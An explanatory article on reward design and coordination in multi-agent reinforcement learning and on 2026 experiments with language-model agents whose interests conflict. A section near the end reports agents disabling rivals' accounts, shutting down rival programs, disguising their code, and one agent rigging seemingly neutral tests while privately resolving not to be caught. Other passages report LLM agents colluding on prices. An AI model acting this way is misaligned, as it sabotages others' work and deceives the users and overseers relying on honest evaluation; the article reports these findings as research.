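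In practice, how much independent learning hurts performance varies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment by Hu and Wellman in which independent learners converged in 20 per cent of trials of one grid game, while learners that also tracked each other's rewards converged in every trial. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later studies in which independent learners, with modest tuning, performed about as well as more elaborate methods on some cooperative tasks.

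Learners can also converge reliably on a bad outcome, in which case better convergence would only make them reach it sooner. According to *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), when two selfish learners repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma and each adjusts its strategy to raise its own reward, they typically end in mutual defection.

### Bonuses that leave the equilibria alone

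Designers often add bonuses because the real reward comes late or rarely, and an agent may never stumble on it. Potential-based shaping is a cautious way of doing this. The designer gives each situation s a potential Φ(s), which is a guess at how promising it is. An agent that moves from s to s′ then receives a bonus of

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that the agent gives to a reward one step later. Moving to a more promising situation earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much.

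The bonuses cancel out over time. Over the first two steps, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, their discounted sum is

[γ · Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ · [γ · Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ² · Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of the middle situation cancels. As the steps continue, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero (or becomes zero at the end of the task, if the end has a potential of zero). The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the total reward for every way of behaving by the same amount, so it doesn't change which one is best.

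Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that a potential-based bonus doesn't change which policies are best for a single agent. Devlin and Kudenko extended this result to groups in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011). The bonus never changes which response to the others is best, so the set of equilibria stays the same, however many agents receive it. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) shows that a bonus of any other form will change the equilibria in at least some games.

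Devlin and Kudenko tested the idea on a small game for two agents. The first agent can choose a safe route worth 9 to both. Otherwise, they earn 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents settled on matching in 72 of 100 runs. With potentials that favoured matching, they did so in every run. With potentials that favoured a mismatch, they never settled on matching and took the safe route instead. They did not settle on mismatching because it is not an equilibrium and the bonuses could not make it one.

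A fourth group of learners received ordinary bonuses of 10 for leaving the safe route and 30 for mismatching, with no later deductions. Mismatching was worth 30 in total, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for the safe route, so the group learned to mismatch.

Potential-based shaping works by changing what agents try first. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it has the same effect as starting the agent with higher estimates for promising situations. Good potentials only save time for a lone learner, which eventually finds the best policy anyway, but in a group they can change which equilibrium the agents reach, because that can depend on early experience.

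Shaping that is guaranteed to preserve a game's equilibria also preserves the bad ones in a social dilemma. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, such shaping adds the same total bonus whether an agent cooperates or defects, so defecting still gives the agent 1 more reward than cooperating. If the same two agents play repeatedly, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, but there can also be cooperative equilibria in which each agent responds to defection by defecting. Shaping can help agents find these. Devlin and Kudenko cite work by Babes and co-authors in which an agent with shaped rewards led one without them to an outcome with a higher average reward.

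Cooperation can also emerge with no change to anyone's reward. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, selfish learners escaped mutual defection when members of their population learned at different speeds. Early on, most of the population stopped forgiving defection, but slow learners kept returning cooperation, which later helped the population cooperate. This suggests that some failures of selfish learners come from how they learn as well as from their objectives.

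Choosing good potentials takes knowledge of the task, and recent work tries to automate the choice. The first proofs assumed that potentials stay fixed during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) set out to remove that limit in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. *MARS-RA* (2026) relies on their extended result to shape rewards with scores for each agent's contribution to a joint task, which change as the agents learn. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its potentials from images. *ARMS* (2026) generates shaping rewards automatically while keeping the equilibria unchanged. None of these methods can fix an incentive failure that has no cooperative equilibrium, because all of them are designed to preserve the existing equilibria.

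### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

Difference rewards do change the equilibria. They pay agent i

D = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ),

where G(z) is the group's result and G(z₋ᵢ) is what the result would have been without agent i. Wolpert and Tumer call a version of this the "wonderful life utility" in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011), because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed. The agent's own choice does not affect the second term, so anything that raises its reward raises the group's result by the same amount.

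On Pigou's roads, this gives the marginal-cost toll. Suppose there are 100 drivers, and a trip on the narrow road takes n/100 hours when n of them use it. Those n drivers spend n²/100 hours between them. Removing one of them saves

n²/100 − (n − 1)²/100 = n/100 + (n − 1)/100.

The group's result is minus the total travel time. Removing one of the n drivers on the narrow road saves that driver's own trip of n/100 hours, plus the (n − 1)/100 hours of delay the driver causes the other n − 1 drivers. That delay equals the toll. Removing a driver from the wide road always saves one hour. The difference reward is therefore −(2n − 1)/100 on the narrow road and −1 on the wide one.

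With 50 drivers on each road, no driver gains by switching. Moving from the narrow road to the wide one would lower a driver's reward from −0.99 to −1, and moving the other way would lower it from −1 to −1.01. The average trip takes the ideal 3/4 of an hour. According to *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), Ramos and co-authors based a reward for route-choosing agents directly on marginal-cost tolling.

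Rewarding every agent with the group's full result would create the same incentives but make learning much harder. Suppose 60 drivers are on the narrow road and one of them tries the wide road. That move alone would cut the total from 76 hours to 75.81. If three others move the opposite way in the same round, the total rises to 76.44, and a driver rewarded by the total learns that leaving the narrow road was a mistake. The driver's difference reward improves from −1.19 to −1 whatever the other three do. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the two aims of difference rewards as aligning each agent with the group and keeping other agents' actions from obscuring the effect of its own.

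The counterfactual, which is the result without the agent, can be hard to calculate. In a congestion problem, the calculation requires little more than a count of users and the delay function of the road the agent chose, since the terms for all the other roads cancel. In a warehouse or a market, nobody observes what would have happened without a given agent. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) notes that designers can estimate the counterfactual when they cannot calculate it. An error in the estimate may be harmless if it does not depend on what the agent does, but the agent will learn to exploit an error that does.

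The reward also covers only what the designer counts as part of the group's result. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026), agents move between patches of land while producing and consuming a shared good. One version of their reward subtracts the harm each agent does to others in its patch by crowding them. It leaves out how a move affects the shared good, so the agents still have no reason to consider that effect.

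Difference rewards, like the marginal-cost toll, can leave a small group stuck in a poor equilibrium, such as the one in which both tolled drivers take the detour.

### Giving weight to the other agent's payoff

A designer can instead make agents care about each other's payoffs. Suppose that each prisoner's reward is its own payoff plus w times the other's. (The weight w corresponds to 1 − α in the earlier formula for mixed motives.) The row agent's reward is then:

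| Prisoner's dilemma with weight w | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 + 2w | 3w |
| Defect | 3 | 1 + w |

In both columns, cooperating is better once w exceeds 1/2, which matches the earlier threshold for α, and the incentive failure is gone.

This depends on the designer training both agents. A selfish agent can still exploit a changed one, getting 3 and leaving it with 0, and more training would not teach the changed agent to defend itself. If its w is 3/4, it values being exploited at 3 · 3/4 = 2.25 and mutual defection at only 1.75. Someone who cared only about the pair's total payoff might accept this, since the total is 3, compared with 2 if both defect, but the exploited agent's owner probably would not.

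The same change also fixes the stag hunt. A lone stag hunter gets nothing, but the other hunter gets 3 instead of 1, so once w exceeds 1/2, hunting stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does. This result depends on the particular payoffs. With different ones, agents that give each other's rewards full weight can still settle on a poor outcome.

### The climbing game

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998), Claus and Boutilier designed a game that shows this. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the number in the cell for their pair of choices.

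| Climbing game | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B | Column agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row agent plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Row agent plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The agents' interests are identical, and the best outcome is for both to play A. But learners start by exploring more or less at random. Against a random partner, the row agent averages −6.3 with A, −7.7 with B and 3.7 with C. The column agent averages −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both therefore drift towards C, where they get 5. The column agent then learns that it can get 6 by playing B while the row agent plays C. After the column agent switches to B, the row agent learns that playing B too gives it 7.

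They stay there because an agent that tries A alone gets −30. If the partner plays only A or B, A is the row agent's best choice only when the partner plays it more than about 77 per cent of the time. For the column agent, the threshold is about 73 per cent. The agents also explore less as training goes on, so they become less likely to try A together often enough.

Putting weight w on the other agent's payoff would not fix this pure miscoordination, because it would multiply every number in the table by 1 + w. Difference rewards would not fix it either, because they would only subtract an amount that the agent cannot influence.

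Better information is not enough either. Claus and Boutilier also studied learners that see each other's actions and learn the value of every pair of actions. Such a learner has learned that a payoff of 11 is available, but it still chooses the best response to its partner's expected action, so it keeps playing B as long as its partner does.

Claus and Boutilier had more success with optimism in a related game, where two different pairs of actions are worth 10 and mixing actions from the two pairs loses 10. Learners that valued each action by its best possible result did badly because they could not agree on which good pair to aim for. Learners that also weighed how likely their partner was to match them reached a good pair every time. These were early tests on tiny games. *QSIM* (2026) uses the climbing game as a benchmark and notes that many algorithms still get stuck at safer outcomes.

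### Fairness penalties and tax planners

*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) reviews several less direct ways researchers have tried to make selfish learners cooperate. In 2018, Hughes and co-authors used inequity aversion, which subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward when payoffs are unequal. Suppose a prisoner loses half a point for every point of difference between the two payoffs. Defecting on a cooperator is then worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating. But against a defector, cooperating is worth −1.5 and defecting is worth 1, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and the agents still need a way to reach the better equilibrium.

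Other researchers let a program learn the incentives. Helou describes a 2024 method by Ivanov and co-authors in which a principal and an agent take turns improving their policies, and the principal learns which payments to offer. These payments act like reward shaping, but someone has to fund them.

The AI Economist, which Zheng and co-authors published in 2022, applied the same idea to taxes. Simulated workers learned how to earn money while a planner learned to set tax schedules to maximize a chosen measure of social welfare. In simple settings, the planner rediscovered solutions from economic theory. In a richer simulated economy, it improved the trade-off between equality and productivity, though some workers learned to game the taxes. The planner is a coordinator in that it sets the rules for everyone, but it influences the workers only through taxes.

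### Learning the reward from group outcomes

All these methods require someone to decide in advance which actions deserve a bonus or a penalty. Caftory and colleagues instead had a program learn this from judgments of how well the whole group had done. They used Harvest, a game in which apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many other apples are nearby. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, and can tag a rival to remove it for a while. If they eat the last apples in a patch, everyone has less to eat later.

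Five agents play a complete episode, and a program scores it on a group measure such as the total harvest. A reward model then looks at pairs of scored episodes. It assigns a number to everything that each agent saw and did, and adds up the numbers for each episode. If the sums are s₁ and s₂, the model's predicted probability that the first episode scored higher is

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).

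With sums of 3 and 2, for example, that is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the numbers until these predictions match the actual scores. Meanwhile, the agents learn from the model's numbers instead of the apples they eat. Each agent still acts on its own limited view and never sees the group's score.

Agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and rewarded for their own apples stripped the orchard and never recovered. Those trained on the learned reward escaped this collapse and harvested sustainably. In one version of the method, the reward model learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by others, a rule nobody had programmed. A second version showed no clear sign of having learned this rule, yet its agents performed about as well, so it is uncertain whether the rule explains the improvement.

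The choice of objective also affected equality among the agents. With the second version, equality steadily declined when the objective was the total harvest alone. When Caftory and colleagues multiplied the harvest by a measure of equality, equality stayed high without reducing the harvest. They had to train a new reward model for each objective, but not redesign the method.

The comparison makes selfish rewards look somewhat worse than they are. An older algorithm, which also rewarded agents for their own apples, depleted the orchard at first but learned to harvest more sustainably after far more training. Caftory and colleagues suggest that their method may have done better partly because the reward model keeps learning from episodes before the collapse, whereas PPO learns only from recent ones. A test against agents rewarded for the group's total harvest would show more clearly what the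 learned reward adds. The results also come from one game, with five runs per method and scores calculated by a formula, which is more consistent than human judges would be.

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that designers should stop writing rewards by hand. Instead, a designer would describe the goal in ordinary language, and a language model would write the reward function and revise it based on how the agents behave. Their main evidence is EUREKA, a system in which GPT-4 wrote rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent.

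EUREKA's success is mainly evidence about single robots. Su and colleagues acknowledge that there are few direct demonstrations with groups, and they propose five experiments to test their claims. They also note that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping, and a model might write a different reward for each meaning. They add that frequent revisions could make the agents' learning less stable.

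Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4 and can probably write better rewards now. But the limits described above apply no matter who writes the reward. To get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a model would still have to remove the advantage of defecting. In the climbing game, even a perfectly accurate reward would still leave two learners stuck at a payoff of 7.

### Coordinating the learners instead

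A coordinator that chose both agents' actions could easily solve the climbing game by trying all nine pairs and picking the one worth 11. But the number of combinations grows very fast with more agents and actions. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions. A coordinator may also be unable to reach every agent once they are at work.

Many systems therefore use a coordinator only during training. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning program can use information about the whole group, but each trained agent acts only on what it observes. The central part is often a critic, a program that estimates how well things are going to help each agent learn which of its actions were useful. Some critics estimate what would have happened if one agent had acted differently, much like the counterfactual in a difference reward. The designer still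 has to specify the reward, so centralised training does not by itself stop selfish agents from defecting.

Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, used a coordinator to fix a subtler problem, bad luck in the data. In their example, two agents get 12 each if both play A and 2 each if both play B. If they choose differently, the one that played A gets 0 and the other gets 6. Against a partner that chooses at random, A averages 6 and B averages 4, so both agents should learn to play A. But if they play four rounds and happen to choose differently every time, each sees A yield 0 and B yield 6, and both shift towards B.

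Each agent has tried A twice and B twice, so neither can detect from its own choices that some combinations of their actions have come up too rarely. Corrado and Hanna's method leaves the agents' rewards unchanged and has a central program choose their actions during training, favouring those combinations.

Averaged over 100 training runs, the share of episodes in which agents solved the task rose by 15 percentage points in a small grid game, 19 in a game where agents push a boulder together and 10 in one where they gather food together. When each agent corrected only its own sample, success rose slightly in the food game, did not change in the boulder game and fell by 20 points in the grid game. The benefit therefore seems to come from coordinating the agents' choices and not just from sampling more evenly.

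But Corrado and Hanna had already changed the rewards in some of their games before adding the coordinator. In the boulder game, a joint push earns 0.1, and they cut the penalty for pushing alone from 0.1 to 0.02. Based on these two numbers alone, an agent with the original penalty should push only if its partner is more than 50 per cent likely to join in. With the smaller penalty, the threshold is about 17 per cent. Without such changes, accurate data would have led the agents to the poor equilibrium more reliably, because avoiding the boulder is better against a partner that is still exploring. In these games, the changed rewards led the agents towards the best outcome on average, and the coordinator kept chance from leading them away from it.

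A mediator can remove a selfish agent's reason to defect, which neither central sampling nor a critic does. In the mediated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the mediator cooperates only if both agents delegate to it. Against a partner that picks among the three options at random, a selfish learner earns an average of 0.67 by cooperating, 1.67 by defecting and 2 by delegating. Random exploration therefore leads two such learners towards delegating, although it leads learners to poor choices in the climbing game.

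An agent that has learned to delegate is also safer among strangers than one that has learned to care about others. Against a defector it gets 1 instead of 0, because the mediator defects on its behalf. In a more complicated game, however, the mediator's plan might itself have to be learned, and the other agents would then have to adapt to the mediator as it changed. The mediator would also have to keep running after training, because the agents' rewards are still selfish and they would have an incentive to defect without it.

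## Which fix works when language-model agents have conflicting interests?

Most people who deploy language-model agents did not train them, so they can change the agents' objectives only by rewriting the agents' instructions. They can also add charges or a coordinator from outside. Several experiments from 2026 test these options on agents with conflicting interests, but none tests all three.

### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

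Tewolde and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They instructed each agent to maximise its own points. The four games included the prisoner's dilemma and the three-person fund that grows by half.

In the third game, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives the lower price minus $2. Naming $4 against $5 therefore pays $6, compared with $5 for matching. The same reasoning favours $3 against $4 and $2 against $3, so careful selfish players end up with $2 each.

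The fourth game is about trust. One player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. If both cooperate, each gets 10. But the second player can keep everything and get 20, leaving the investor with nothing. An investor who expects this doesn't invest, and both get 4.

Each game also came in versions with an added mechanism:

- **Repetition:** The same agents play again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
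- **Reputation:** Agents change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediator or contract:** Each agent proposes one, the group votes, and the winning proposal applies.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what agents get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an average payoff of 1.8 scores 0.8.

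| Mechanism | Score with all models equally common | Score after better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. Contracts and mediators both clearly helped. Contracts scored higher than mediators, but that difference is less certain because each combination of models played only three times and the two scores' margins of error just overlap.

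The right-hand column shows what would happen if users gradually abandoned models that earn less. The calculation starts with equal shares of all six models. In each of 1,000 steps, models with above-average earnings gain share and the others lose it. With no mechanism, the other models drive out GPT-4o by exploiting its cooperation. With repetition, mediators or contracts, models that use the mechanism well gain share, and cooperation becomes almost universal.

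This calculation changes only how common each model is, and the models don't learn, so it can't show whether a model built to exploit a mediator or a contract would succeed. Still, the agents mostly explained their choices as ways to maximise their own payoff, so their cooperation did not depend on goodwill. This is the main argument for such mechanisms over instructions to be kinder, which any user can leave out.

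The program that ran the games also enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's plan, free of charge and without mistakes, but in a real deployment someone would have to do that work.

### Why the same guarantee gave different results

In theory, mediators, contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation are equally good. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each can make full cooperation an equilibrium, as long as repeated play is likely enough to continue. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and which equilibrium the agents reach depends on how much each agent has to work out for itself.

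Contracts require the least reasoning from agents, because once everyone has accepted a good contract, cooperating is each agent's best choice whatever the others do. In the three-person fund, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting in every case. Most groups also needed only one agent to design a good contract, since all the members could vote for that agent's proposal.

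Each agent must still delegate its decision to the mediator, and the two weakest models often failed to do so. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best option but then picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable". In the prisoner's dilemma with the mediator described earlier, an agent that cooperates directly instead of delegating gets nothing if its partner delegates. GPT-4o scored 0.24 on average with mediators, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored about 0.86.

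In a repeated game, an agent has to predict how its partners will respond. If two prisoners always cooperate, each expects 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points over the whole game. A prisoner who defects gets 3 in the first round. If the partner then always defects, the later rounds are worth 0.8 · 1/(1 − 0.8) = 4, for a total of 7, so cooperating is better against such a partner. Yet in the fund and the traveller's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, which gave the others a reason to retaliate.

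Anthropic saw a more complete failure when its agents played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards. Anthropic attributes this to similar agents' tendency to act alike. Tewolde and colleagues tested many mixed groups, whose members may be less likely to act alike.

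Cooperation through reputation is even harder, because a stranger's past defection may have been a justified punishment. Agents cooperated less when they had the fuller record, even though it should help them tell punishers from cheats. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Under these conditions, a few early defections can undermine cooperation across the whole group.

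Contracts also had weaknesses. Claude averaged only 0.56 with them, while Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Contracts were also the only mechanism that failed to solve the stag hunt for GPT-4o and Qwen. Players in a stag hunt need only some assurance that the others will join in, and a scheme of payments may make this simple problem harder for a weaker model.

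### Running down a shared reserve

The energy experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues shows that agents can also miss a good equilibrium even when they need no special mechanism to reach it. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 shared a reserve for 24 rounds. They could not communicate and did not know when the run would end. In the instructions, the researchers warned them that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but did not ask them to preserve it.

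After using their own stored power, the four agents together still needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full, and the researchers varied this maximum rate. When it was at least 11 kilowatt-hours a round, all three model families kept the reserve at or very near half full. At 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round, agents emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs.

They could have avoided this at little cost. Each night they needed about 1.8 kilowatt-hours more than the reserve could replace, less than 5 per cent of the 40 they used in total. Because they drew too much early on, they had to buy far more power from the grid later. At least 93 per cent of those purchases came in the second half of the run.

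More reasoning cut the reserve's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46 to 10 per cent with Gemini, but did not reduce it with GPT or Grok.

The experiment did not test any remedy, but its calculations suggest that a coordinator would help. If selfish users give each round 90 per cent of the weight of the round before, they run the reserve down when it refills slowly. A planner who is just as impatient, but sets one policy for all four users, maintains the reserve. The planner counts the harm that each withdrawal does to the other three users, so it needs less patience to favour restraint.

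This planner also knows exactly how the reserve works, which a real one might not. A charge on each unit drawn could have a similar effect, because it would turn part of a future loss into an immediate one. Agents that neglect the future might respond more readily to a charge than to a warning.

### How far instructions can go

Rewriting the agents' instructions is the cheapest option. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested it on five agents that produced images, text, video, code and speech. The agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power, and in each of five rounds every agent requested between 2 and 8 units. If the requests came to more than 20, the server multiplied each of them by

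(20 / total requests)².

This rule punishes the group but still rewards the agent that asks for more. If all five ask for 4 units, each gets 4. An agent that raises its request to 8 brings the total to 24 and receives 8 · (20/24)² = 5.6 units, while the others fall to 2.8. If all five ask for 8, each gets 2, but an agent that lowers its request to 4 gets 1.2. This is an incentive failure like the prisoner's dilemma, because asking for 8 is a selfish agent's best choice whatever the others do, but the group gets half as much computing power if everyone does it.

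Each agent had two goals, to do its own task well and to avoid triggering the cuts. One set of instructions put the agent's own task first, another put avoiding the cuts first, and a third did not rank the two. The last two led to smaller cuts than the first, but none eliminated them. After every round, the agents received a report on the allocations and the size of the cut. Some still refused to lower their requests and left it to the others to lower theirs.

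The experiment is only weak evidence against changing objectives in general. It tested each set of instructions just three times, and even the agents that put the system first still had their own task as a second goal. The instructions also didn't tell them how to share the sacrifice. An instruction to ask for exactly 4 units might have worked better. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, a written procedure similarly helped agents that were withholding information from one another.

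Huang and colleagues conclude that such systems may need stronger coordination or hard limits, though they tested neither. A hard limit would be easy to set on this server. If the server rejected any request above 4 units, the total could never exceed 20, whatever the agents' objectives. It would be harder to decide whether a video agent should get more than a text agent.

### A prohibition with and without fines

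The market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues directly compares instructions with enforcement. Two firms, each run by GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeatedly chose how much to make of two products. They could not communicate. Pairs using the same model colluded about as much as pairs using different models. The table gives the results for 90 runs under each condition.

| | No restraint | Written prohibition | Monitor and fines |
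|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The small improvement with the prohibition could easily be due to chance, and the prohibition's effect varied between models. With it, average collusion on a scale from 0 to 4 fell from 3.2 to 2.4 between two copies of Grok but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 between two copies of GPT-5 Mini. The monitor and fines reduced collusion in all six pairings.

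The design of the fines follows from a simple condition. Suppose that collusion raises a firm's profit from π_N to π_C. If collusion leads to a penalty with probability p, and the penalty costs the firm S on average, then collusion does not pay when

p · S ≥ π_C − π_N.

The market is based on an earlier experiment by Lin and co-authors. This example uses that experiment's numbers. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity on sale. One firm can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and its rival's costs are reversed. When the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it does best by making 60 units, which sell for 70 each and earn it 1,800. Collusion therefore earns each firm an extra 356 a round.

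The lowest fine is 35 per cent of a round's profit, or 630. If the monitor fined firms in half of all collusive rounds, the expected fine would be 315, and collusion would still be more profitable than competing. The next level is 75 per cent, or 1,350. The expected fine would then be 675, and firms would do better to compete. To deter collusion, the monitor has to fine at least 56 per cent of collusive rounds at the lower level but only 26 per cent at the higher one.

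Both sides of the condition must cover the same period. In the experiment, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, and firms received a warning before any fine. Four rounds of collusion would earn a firm an extra 1,422, more than twice the lowest fine. A firm could therefore profit by colluding until its first fine and then stopping, unless the fine also took back its earlier gains.

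The threat of punishment was rarely enough on its own. The monitor intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. It suspended firms only 12 times, so removing firms from the market can explain only a small part of the fall from 45 severe cases to 5. The threat of suspension may still have influenced the other firms.

This remedy combines a coordinator with fines. The coordinator monitors firms and decides when to fine them, and the fines make collusion less profitable. No group received the monitoring and regular status notices without the fines, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the monitoring and notices.

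The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The researchers tried several versions of the monitor and its penalties in pilot runs before choosing one, but they describe no similar search for the best wording of the prohibition. More importantly, the prohibition was only text in a prompt. A developer could instead train a model to compete or to care about customers, and this experiment didn't test how well that would work.

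It is also unclear whether customers benefited, because collusion was measured by how far the firms had divided the market between them, which does not always raise prices. In the earlier experiment, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. At those quantities, the price would be 57.5, lower than under competition. The fall in profits does not show that customers benefited either, since some of it came from the fines.

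### Sellers who can only see prices

Banning private messages may not be enough to prevent price matching, though it would be simpler than monitoring a whole market. Anthropic repeated its pricing game with no direct communication between the sellers, who all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise their own profit. The sellers still matched prices to the penny, using a public listings board where they could see one another's prices.

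A public board can support collusion because it makes cheating easy to see. Suppose three sellers each charge 15 for something that costs them 10. A seller who cuts the price to 14 wins all the customers until the others match the cut, and then all three share the same customers at a lower profit. If the others respond quickly, the first seller gains little from the cut and may decide to keep the price at 15. Repetition can support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason.

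Matching prices alone don't prove collusion. Sellers with the same costs would also charge nearly the same price under fierce competition, but that price would be close to the wholesale price. Anthropic describes the result as collusion but doesn't report how far above the wholesale price the sellers settled.

Anthropic did not test a remedy in this game. A monitor like the one in the market experiment could in principle detect silent collusion, since it looks at what firms do rather than what they say to each other. But it would need the sellers' costs to tell a cartel price from a competitive one. Hiding prices from rivals would make cheating on a cartel harder to see, but could also make it harder for customers to compare offers.

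### Agents that settle their own conflicts

Some newer models can resolve a direct conflict without an outside fix. In another experiment by Anthropic, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. At first, no agent knew about the others. Only one version could be in use at a time, so at most one agent could succeed.

The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their code as someone else's. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of each model's 120 runs ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce.

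In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. That person can weigh the users' competing wishes, but only after the agents have done some damage. In several Mythos runs, the agents reached a truce only after one had locked out the rest. Giving each agent separate permissions from the start would have prevented much of the fighting, whichever model was involved.

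In other runs, copies of Mythos 5 set up their own coordinator by agreeing to test the three versions against each other and keep the one that performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and its private reasoning included a reminder not to be caught doing so. The Rust version won, and the other two agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set.

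## Does a lead agent help language-model agents share work and resources?

In Anthropic's software-rewriting experiment, the three agents could not all succeed at their tasks. More often, agents that work for different people compete mildly for something they share, and a compromise would suit nearly everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested putting one agent in charge, along with several other remedies, in 77 scenarios with up to five models. Putting an agent in charge sometimes made matters worse, and the best remedy varied by setting.

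### One agent per user, or one for everyone

In each scenario, several users want something from the same limited resource. Paliskara and colleagues compared teams, in which every user has their own agent, with a single agent that receives all the users' requests. They call the single agent a "coordinator", although it has no other agents to coordinate. A lead is an orchestrator, an extra agent that joins a team and directs the users' agents.

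The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in teams whose members could message one another. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes.

| Shared resource | Team | Single agent | A remedy that worked | Team with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight token budget | 30% of the best possible value | 64% | A lead that ranks jobs by value | Better than the single agent with 4 or 8 users |
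| Queue for merging code | 81% of the best possible value | 92% | A stated order of priority, without a lead | 96% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% success | 84.3% | New instructions for every agent | 95.3% |
| Group orders and bookings | Honours 44% of requests | 88% | No checkout while messages are unread | Rescues 73.1% of failed runs |

### A shared token budget

In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each leave an agent in charge of some overnight jobs. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. The jobs start automatically and take 15 hours. If nobody stops any of them, the budget runs out after about five hours, before any job finishes.

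Two of the four researchers had told their agents that their jobs could wait, and dropping those jobs would save 162 million tokens. Dropping the five least useful of a third researcher's ten runs would then bring the total down to 99 million. The researchers had therefore accepted most of the necessary cuts in advance, so the failure in this scenario was closer to miscoordination than to an incentive failure.

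Sonnet 5, a smaller Claude model, did even worse than Opus 5. Its teams reached 12 per cent of the best possible value, while a single Sonnet 5 agent reached 32 per cent. Without messages, teams reached 7 per cent with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

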